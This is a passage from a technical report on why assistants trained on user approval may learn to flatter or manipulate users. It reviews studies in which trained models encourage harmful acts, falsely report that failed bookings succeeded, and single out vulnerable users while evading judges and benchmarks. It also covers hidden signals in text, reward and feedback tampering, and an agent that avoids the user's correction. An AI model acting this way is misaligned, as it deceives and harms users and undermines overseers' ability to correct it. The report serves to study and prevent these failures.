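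Partial blocking doesn't make the honest reply optimal either. If the next turn's reward has weight γ, flattery beats honesty by 0.10 at every value of γ. Flattery is optimal when γ is below 0.5, and withholding beats it when γ is above 0.5, because 0.60 + 0.95γ then exceeds 0.75 + 0.65γ.

The block also removes the reward for some good behaviour. If the assistant can't repair the schedule until it knows when the user gets the keys, a reply that asks for the date might also have a 0.60 chance of thanks now and a 0.95 chance once the repair arrives. These rewards are the same as for withholding, so an objective that leaves out the second turn discourages the useful question just as much.

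### Reliance that pays off only later

The case for blocking is strongest when influence builds up over many conversations. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. A number ε stands for the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and each message changes it to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If a person follows a fifth of the advice (ε = 0.20), with η = 0.1 and δ = 0, one message raises ε to 0.28. These numbers are this report's own illustration. Engaging or flattering messages have a high η. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later, the driver can't reconstruct the route alone.

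The adviser in this model gets a reward for approval in each round. If later rounds count for more than a certain threshold, the optimal adviser builds up the person's reliance to earn later rewards. Below that threshold, it just answers. In one worked example, the optimal adviser never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Resetting the memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, although it doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

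A one-turn objective gives later rounds a weight of zero, so a reply gains nothing by building reliance that would raise reward in those rounds (own inference). This helps because nobody has to identify such replies, which would be hard to do one at a time. Oberman points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes their behaviour would miss it.

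This protection covers only cases where encouraging reliance lowers the reward now and raises it later. If a flattering reply earns thanks immediately and also makes the user more dependent, the one-turn objective rewards the reply for the thanks, and the dependence grows as a side effect. Oberman's model also omits changes in what the person wants, which he leaves to future work.

### Costs that a short horizon hides

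Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find that the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards, affects influence in several ways. They say an incentive for influence exists if every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive and includes side effects.

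Two of the effects that Carroll and colleagues describe favour short horizons. A system can't carry out influence that takes ten steps if training covers only five. A short horizon can also leave too little time for later rewards to make up for an initial loss. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step gets a reward of −100 under Bob's original preferences, but each further step gets 100 under his new ones, so the influence becomes worthwhile from the third step. They also prove that, in a simple class of such settings, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if it leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

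The third effect favours long horizons. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Flattery in the moving-schedule example could similarly reduce later reward, because the user may discover that the van is coming too early and be annoyed in the next message. The diagram then needs another arrow, from T1 to Z2, which creates an eleventh path from the first reply to R2. Farquhar and colleagues include arrows of this kind in the multi-step diagram of their paper on delicate states. If the discovery lowers the chance of thanks in the second turn below 0.55, the flattering reply's two-turn total falls below the honest reply's 1.30 (own derivation).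 A one-turn objective removes every path to R2, so it leaves out this loss as well as the gains from withholding.

Several papers from 2026 attribute much of the problem to short horizons. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, argues that training on momentary preferences favours replies that validate the user's framing, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes, and that those outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals. The moving-schedule example supports the claim about momentary preferences. But if the user never traces the trouble with the van back to the assistant, including a second turn adds the reward for withholding and no penalty for flattery.

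Carroll and colleagues show that it may be unsafe either to lengthen or to shorten the horizon. In one constructed example, influence is impossible over one step, possible but not worthwhile over two to five, optimal over six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards. They also describe a recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but creates one to encourage addiction. The right horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given product, and a developer may not know that in advance.

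### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing all foresight. Training counts only the reward for the current step, but an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step seems for what comes later. The agent picks the action that maximises the sum of the two, so it can learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step is good.

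In the moving schedule example, an overseer who reads the conversation might add 0.20 to the reply that asks when the keys arrive, because the repair depends on the answer. This raises the reply's reward to 0.80, above flattery's 0.75 (own numbers). The overseer would add nothing to the reply that only withholds the solution. However, flattery still earns 0.75, and an overseer can also be misled. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn the reward.

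Their experiments test whether MONA prevents manipulation that takes more than one step. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, so its code got a high reward but did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although both methods used the same rewards.

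In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The data were constructed so that knowing the nationality gave an advantage. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for one nationality than for another.

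The hidden signal came back when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model then learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. Training still counted only one step, but the reward for that step depended on what happened afterwards. For this reason, MONA requires that the approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. A user's next message is such a consequence, so a developer who used it as the approval would break this rule.

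Approval also has a drawback, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that this drawback outweighed the benefit for the systems of the time, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead. They also don't claim that the method is guaranteed to prevent manipulation, since a system can stumble on the first step of a longer manipulation because that step happens to earn an immediate reward, and then learn to exploit it.

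### Selection among model versions

A one-turn objective controls what the gradient rewards, but developers also choose between versions of a model, and that choice can depend on what happens over many turns. Suppose a company runs two versions of its assistant, one that tends to flatter and one that tends to withhold. It adds up the thanks each version receives over two turns and keeps the one with the higher total. That is the withholding version, with 1.55 against 1.40, even though neither version's training credited a reply with anything beyond its own turn (own example).

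In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in very simple settings. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A one-step objective is supposed to hide incentives to change the future. They asked whether a second, outer level of learning can reveal those incentives again.

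In the first test with rewards, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current choice and its previous one. Defecting always added 0.5 to the current reward but reduced the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent learned by policy gradient, and its choices got no credit for rewards in later rounds, so it should have learned to defect, and it almost always did.

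Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The gradient still favoured defection, but agents that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when they were compared, so they were copied. More frequent comparisons and larger populations made cooperation more likely.

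Cooperation emerged even when the comparison covered a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. They found a similar effect without an outer level when they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Three of five runs still settled at about 80–90% cooperation when later rewards had zero weight. A reward for the current turn can therefore carry credit for earlier behaviour if the same policy produced the current and earlier behaviour.

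That could also happen in a chat (own inference). If an assistant has flattered a user for weeks, the user's good mood today raises the reward for whatever the assistant writes today, including more flattery. Training on the current turn may then credit the latest flattering reply for the mood that earlier ones created.

Their second environment was a simulated news service with several types of users and articles. At each step, the simulation picked a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender chose which type of article to put at the top. The user then clicked on an article according to their interests. The top article made that type of user more or less loyal, depending on how much they liked it, and always increased their interest in its topic. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks, so it could become more accurate by learning about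 its users or by making them more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Population-based training used 20 learners and compared their accuracy every ten steps. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy but less below that level.

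The simulation guarantees some drift, because showing an article always increases interest in its topic. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection can speed up and enlarge such drift, but not that it does so in real products. It also used a tiny network and no language model. Still, developers often select between versions, so they should check the measure they select on as well as the reward they train on.

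Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever the first one did. In the cooperation test, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and frequent comparisons. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation. For an assistant, it would mean giving each user a different version of the model at every turn.

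### When a turn covers more

The effect of a one-turn objective depends on what the developer counts as a turn. If the developer waits for two messages from the user and adds their rewards, all twelve paths from the first reply lead to the reward, and withholding is optimal again.

In one of the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both. Agents trained on a single step, with approval for sensible moves, did the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They give a single turn of dialogue as an example of a natural step, but a turn in which an assistant works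 for hours and sends progress reports could give it much more room to influence the user.

A reward can also cover a long period even when the training code handles one reply at a time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several user behaviours over different periods, whereas earlier work predicted a single positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour the model is exploiting and penalize it. The predictions can also include the long-term harms of flattery. But any predicted behaviour that depends on the user's later state restores a path that the one-turn objective was meant to remove (own derivation).

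*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) supports this kind of extension because judging single replies misses delayed and cumulative effects. It also says that developers must state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values. The choice of measure matters because scoring how often the user comes back would reward dependence, while scoring what the user can still do without help would penalize it.

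Repeated retraining can make the effective horizon even longer. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts how long a user's session will last after each possible video and shows the video with the highest prediction, much as YouTube did in 2016. The system makes one choice at a time, without planning. But the company then collects data from the new recommender, retrains the predictor and repeats the process. Each round estimates the long-term value of the current policy and then improves it, which is a standard way to solve a reinforcement learning problem over the full horizon. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender eventually reaches the same policy as one trained to plan for the whole session.

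Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions contain errors, users change over time, and recommenders often filter or reorder the results. These complications may weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much. Carroll and colleagues also suggest treating the horizon of a system retrained in this way as the longest period its metrics cover.

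## What happened when models were trained on users' feedback

A causal diagram can't show whether training will find the replies that earn reward by influencing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been trained for safety. Before the experiments, it gave almost no harmful replies, except for some when users asked for advice.

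### The simulated users

The experiment had four settings, which Williams and colleagues divided into narrower topics such as gambling and flight bookings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that training never repeated one.

| Setting | The user's situation | Instruction to the simulated rater | Assistant replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants to do something harmful, such as stealing or drinking | the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision | 1 |
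| Booking assistance | wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | the user dislikes errors | 2 |
| Action advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the user is emotional and rates by feeling | 2 |
| Political questions | asks about a disputed issue | the user prefers replies that match their ideology | 1 |

A language model read each reply and predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10. This rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in the action-advice setting. Williams and colleagues found Llama too unrealistic there and used GPT-4o-mini instead. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the rater gave it. In the settings with two replies, a language model also wrote the user's follow-up message.

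Action advice had an extra step after the assistant's reply. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go through with the harmful action, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether the user did. A user who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise later ratings.

Williams and colleagues trained the model in rounds until the ratings stopped rising. In each round, the current model held new conversations, which they ranked by average rating. They treated the top sixteenth as conversations with a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as conversations with a thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes the replies in good examples more likely and those in bad examples less likely, without needing two replies to the same prompt.

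### What the models learned

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged users to act on the urges they had described. It told a simulated pharmacist that taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets was a clever plan. In one version of this setting, the share of conversations with vulnerable users that were harmful reached 100% for the most harmful topics. On political questions, the model came to agree with even the most extreme views.

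In booking assistance, the model often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In action advice, it left out the risks, and simulated users took the harmful action much more often.

In most settings, GPT-4o-mini judged whether a conversation was harmful or deceptive. In the action advice setting, Williams and colleagues counted the harmful actions directly. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also found it with a second training method that learned only from the highest-rated conversations, although that method was slower and less reliable.

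The instructions to the raters largely determined which replies would score well. A rater who must assume that the user wants approval for overspending will give a high rating to a reply that approves. The booking assistant was also told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The more informative result is therefore how quickly training found these replies. It relied only on random variation in the output of a model with safety training, and that safety training often discouraged the highest-rated replies.

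The experiment also tests a limited kind of influence. In therapy talk, the rater's instruction fixes what the user wants before the assistant replies, so the reply can make the user feel affirmed but can't change what the user wants. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as those to a person's preferences or values. Feeling affirmed is still part of the user's state, so feedback gaming fits the diagram's path through that state, but the experiment doesn't show that training would lead a model to change what people want.

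### One turn was enough

In therapy talk and political questions, each conversation had one reply and one rating, so the objective covered only one turn and there was no later reward to block. The model still learned to encourage theft and to agree with extreme views, so removing credit for rewards from later turns isn't enough to prevent such behaviour.

The two-reply settings are a weaker test. Williams and colleagues ranked each conversation by the average of its two ratings and used every reply in a selected conversation as a training example. Each reply therefore got credit for both ratings, even though the second reply couldn't have affected the first rating.

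A one-turn objective would probably have affected these two settings differently (own inference). A false claim that a booking succeeded would still get a high rating, because it pleases the user at once. In action advice, part of the gain comes from the user's good experience after acting, and a one-turn objective would remove that part. Action advice most clearly models a change in the user, and it is also the setting where a response got credit for reward from a later turn.

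Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. These runs therefore don't show that a longer horizon is safe.

### Targeting the vulnerable 2%

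Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore included two types of users in therapy talk. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that affirmed a harmful decision, while the others wanted the chatbot to advise against it. Notes accompanying each opening message described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

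Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful plans when talking to those users and to behave properly with almost everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell.

To represent this, the diagram needs another chance node, V, for the user's vulnerability, with arrows to H and Z. V affects H because vulnerable users write differently, or because the notes describe them differently. V affects Z because these users respond differently to the same reply. The information link from H to A then lets the assistant choose its reply according to signs of V. The assistant's reply cannot change V, so there is no incentive to control V, but V can have a response incentive, meaning that the best reply depends on it.

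The moving-schedule example shows why targeting can be optimal even when vulnerable users are rare (own derivation). Suppose 2% of users respond as before, writing thanks with probability 0.75 after flattery and 0.65 after honesty. The other 98% recognize the flattery, and it leaves them content with probability only 0.3. They write thanks with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 after flattery and still 0.65 after honesty.

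| Policy | Vulnerable users | Other users | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| Flatter everyone | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.456 |
| Flatter only vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.652 |

To maximize reward, the assistant should be honest with everyone if it has no information about V, and flatter only the 2% of users who are vulnerable if it has perfect information. Flattering them raises the average reward by only 0.002, too little for a developer to notice, but raises the reward from vulnerable users by 0.10. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, training favors flattering vulnerable users, however few they are. Having fewer examples slows the learning but doesn't reverse it.

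In practice, the assistant has to guess whether a user is vulnerable. With these numbers, flattery increases its expected reward only if the probability that the user is vulnerable is above two thirds. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the assistant needs a clue that is more than 98 times as common among them as among other users. If half are vulnerable, the clue need only be more than twice as common.

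Williams and colleagues changed the clues in four further tests, with half of the users vulnerable:

- With no notes but fairly clear signs in the opening message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With much subtler signs, it struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn conversations.
- With identical openings, it could identify vulnerable users only from how they talked later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of those with others.
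- With favourite colour as the only difference, it learned to treat users who liked red as vulnerable and those who liked blue as not.

A developer can't prevent targeting just by deleting the word "gullible" from a user's profile, because the model can use any feature that correlates with vulnerability, including one that appears in the conversation itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit label may even have slowed the learning, because the original model was more careful with people described as gullible.

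Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, which found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions.

### Safety data and judges

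Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often hardly changed. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. The test prompts didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The researchers first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This data came from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and made up as much as 75% of the training data. It reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was. The safety data taught the model how to answer other prompts, while the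 simulated ratings still rewarded harmful replies to vulnerable users.

In the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini judged conversations and could remove them before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving it a short instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, with anything scored above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best, and their benefits were not additive when combined.

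In booking assistance, the filter led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steer users away from booking at all. The judge missed many of these subtler manipulations, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. A user will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but may never realise that the assistant talked them out of a trip because the booking tool had failed.

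In therapy talk and political questions, the filter failed in a different way. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained.

In both cases, the judge controls which conversations enter training, but the user's rating still ranks those that pass, so the path through the user's state remains (own analysis). If a judge rejected every reply that called the moving schedule perfect, training could still favor a reply that praised the user's careful planning and never mentioned the keys.

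Having the model write out its reasoning before replying didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to do this, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Such reasoning isn't reliable evidence of why a model acts as it does, because it may not match the process that produced the reply.

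### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as those involving memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift, but it didn't quantify the ratings' contribution. The episode is consistent with the experiment by Williams and colleagues,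 but it doesn't establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy.

A thumbs rating also differs from a next message (this report's own comparison). The rating is an explicit judgement, so nobody has to infer whether the user was satisfied. But rating is optional, and how users feel affects whether they do it. A next message comes whenever the conversation continues, and the assistant reads it before replying again. In the diagram, a thumbs rating replaces M and still depends on both the task result and the user's state.

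OpenAI's description of its training suggests that users didn't rate the replies the model wrote during training. The model wrote several replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scored them with reward signals. The scores presumably came from a model that predicted ratings from earlier data (own inference). If so, the new replies couldn't influence users during that stage of training.

OpenAI also relied on users' approval to choose between model versions when deciding whether to release the update. A small number of users tested the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the update because of the positive signals from users.

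OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Doing so could penalize flattery that users later regret, but as Carroll and colleagues showed, a longer horizon can also reward influence whose effects take longer to appear.

### A heart emoji as the reward

Meta ran a more controlled test on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart emoji, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to them.

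| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because only the weight differed, these changes can be attributed to the heart reward, whereas GPT-4o's changes can't be attributed to the thumbs ratings in the same way. The absolute effect was small. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase is roughly 280 more hearts per million prompts. The replies became more cheerful but not longer, and contained about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

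The model with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason and saying goodbye repeatedly. It had learned to copy a sign of a satisfied user. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data.

Han and colleagues' experiment shows that training on approval can increase approval from real people while lowering a separate measure of helpfulness. They didn't measure whether the users' moods or beliefs changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from influencing users.

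### How people rate flattering replies

Experiments that assign people to different replies can measure both how much users approve of a reply and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict where most outside readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

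| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a larger version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that a single interaction could make people less willing to take responsibility.

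These results support both parts of the incentive with real people, since the reply changed the user's beliefs and the more flattering reply got higher ratings. They don't show that the change in belief caused the higher rating, because people may just enjoy reading praise. The effects on belief and willingness to repair were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, so results from imagined or simulated situations may overstate how easily replies influence users.

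*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well they work. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and included decisions with real stakes. Williams and colleagues could measure the tactics, but they had only a simulation for judging whether those tactics worked.

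In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average.

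Training on approval would reward such replies only if this pattern existed, but the pattern has other explanations. Some users asked the assistant to make decisions for them and may have given a thumbs-up because it did what they asked. Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same user would have rated a different reply.

They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. This mostly meant serious personal crises, not gullibility, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% in the simulation. If one in 300 users responded to flattery like the vulnerable users in the moving-schedule example, a clue would have to be about 600 times as common among them as among other users before flattery raised the expected reward (own calculation). That would be hard to meet, but people in crisis often disclosed abuse, bereavement or suicidal thoughts over dozens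 of messages, which could give an assistant much stronger clues than one opening message.

User ratings can also miss the harm completely. Sharma and colleagues found that some people had acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to rate the assistant badly.

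## Using users' replies to train the reward model

Developers can use a user's message to train the reward model instead of using it to score the reply it answers. After users respond to the assistant's replies, the developers fit a new reward model to those responses and use it to score the assistant's later replies. A reply can no longer raise its own reward by influencing the user, but it may raise the rewards of later replies by changing the model that will score them.

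In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a reward model from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction, with engaged follow-up questions counting as positive, and discarded the messages that stayed ambiguous. They trained the reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples, each a conversation and a reply with a score from 1 to 4.

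A small number of messages can change such a model a lot. Users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a sensitive request, so Peng and colleagues looked for such complaints and corrected about 572 of them, roughly 0.3% of the data. On test questions where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. An assistant that influenced a few hundred messages on one subject might therefore change how the next reward model scores that subject (own inference).

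### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term feedback tampering for certain ways an agent can influence the training or updating of its reward function. The people who set up the training assume that certain conditions will hold, under which the reward function should come to match what they want, and an agent tampers if it causes one of those conditions to fail. An assistant that repairs a schedule and gets a thank-you also influences the next reward model, but this isn't tampering because it does so in the way its developer intended.

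This meaning is broader than Williams and colleagues' meaning, which covers only deep and lasting changes to a person. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem for a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. The user may come to approve of actions they would not have endorsed before the assistant influenced them.

To model tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the reward function as part of the world that the agent acts on. At step t the world is in state S_t and the agent takes action A_t. The parameters Θ_t define the reward function in use at that step, and Θ* defines the one the user intends. The agent receives

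R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t),

although the user wants a high value of R(S_t; Θ*). The reward function can change between steps, and the new one follows the distribution

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t).

Θ* appears here because the user's corrections depend on what the user wants, and A_t appears because the agent's behaviour can affect those corrections or change the function directly. Two paths lead from the first action to the next reward:

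- A1 → S2 → R2: the action changes the world, and the reward function scores the result.
- A1 → Θ2 → R2: the action changes the reward function itself.

The designer wants the agent to earn reward only by changing the world. But the path through Θ2 means that the agent may have an incentive to control its own reward function. (It has none if, for example, the function already gives every state the highest possible reward.)

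In a chat, the path to the new reward function usually runs through a person (own derivation). One such path is A1 → Z1 → M1 → Θ2 → R2, where the reply changes the user's state, the user's message enters the training data, and the new reward model scores a later reply. There is also a path A1 → T1 → M1 → Θ2 → R2, which the developer wants because it lets the reward model learn which replies solve problems.

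### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward function initially favours rocks. When the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares hold these values, and stepping on either square switches its value between −1 and +1. The agent is not supposed to go around the user or step on those two squares.

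An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. With two rocks and one diamond, it earns 3 per step once all three are in the goal area. The initial function would give 2 for the rocks alone, and the corrected one 1 for the diamond alone (own arithmetic). The user's correction therefore lowers the reward the agent can get, while tampering raises it.

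### Scoring with the reward function already in place

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent judge possible futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over later steps t, so it can increase that sum by changing a later Θ_t. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's rule maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. It can't change Θ_k, because the reward function at step k was in place before the agent chose its action.

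This rule can make an agent undo its own work. It may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that plan for such changes of objective with agents that ignore them.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function has a reason to protect the present one. A different function would lead it to act differently later, and the present function would rate those actions lower. The path is A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3, where the present function computes R3. An agent that ignores the changes chooses each action as if its reward function would never change. Its plan contains no path from Θ2 to the reward, so it has no incentive to change the function or to protect it.

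| Agent | Behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, plans for later changes | avoids the user and the two value squares, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores later changes | doesn't avoid the user or alter the values, and collects diamonds |

The agent in the middle row never alters its reward function, but it breaks the intended conditions by avoiding the user. The agent in the last row starts with the wrong objective and ends with the right one because it lets the user correct it. However, it has no incentive to seek the correction, so it might never receive one if the user stood far from the rocks (own inference).

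These results assume that certain arrows are missing. The right-hand column gives this report's own examples of how each assumption could fail for an assistant.

| Assumption | Which agent needs it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function doesn't directly affect the state of the world | both | the developer uses the new reward model to decide which version to release |
| The reward function gives no information about how the world will change | only the agent that plans for changes | the new reward model reveals what users will respond to |
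| The reward for a future step depends on the state at that step, not on the reward function then in place | both | the developer adds a bonus for scoring well under the next reward model |

If all three assumptions hold, the only incentive the planning agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The agent that ignores changes has no incentive to influence the function, and this requires only the assumptions marked "both".

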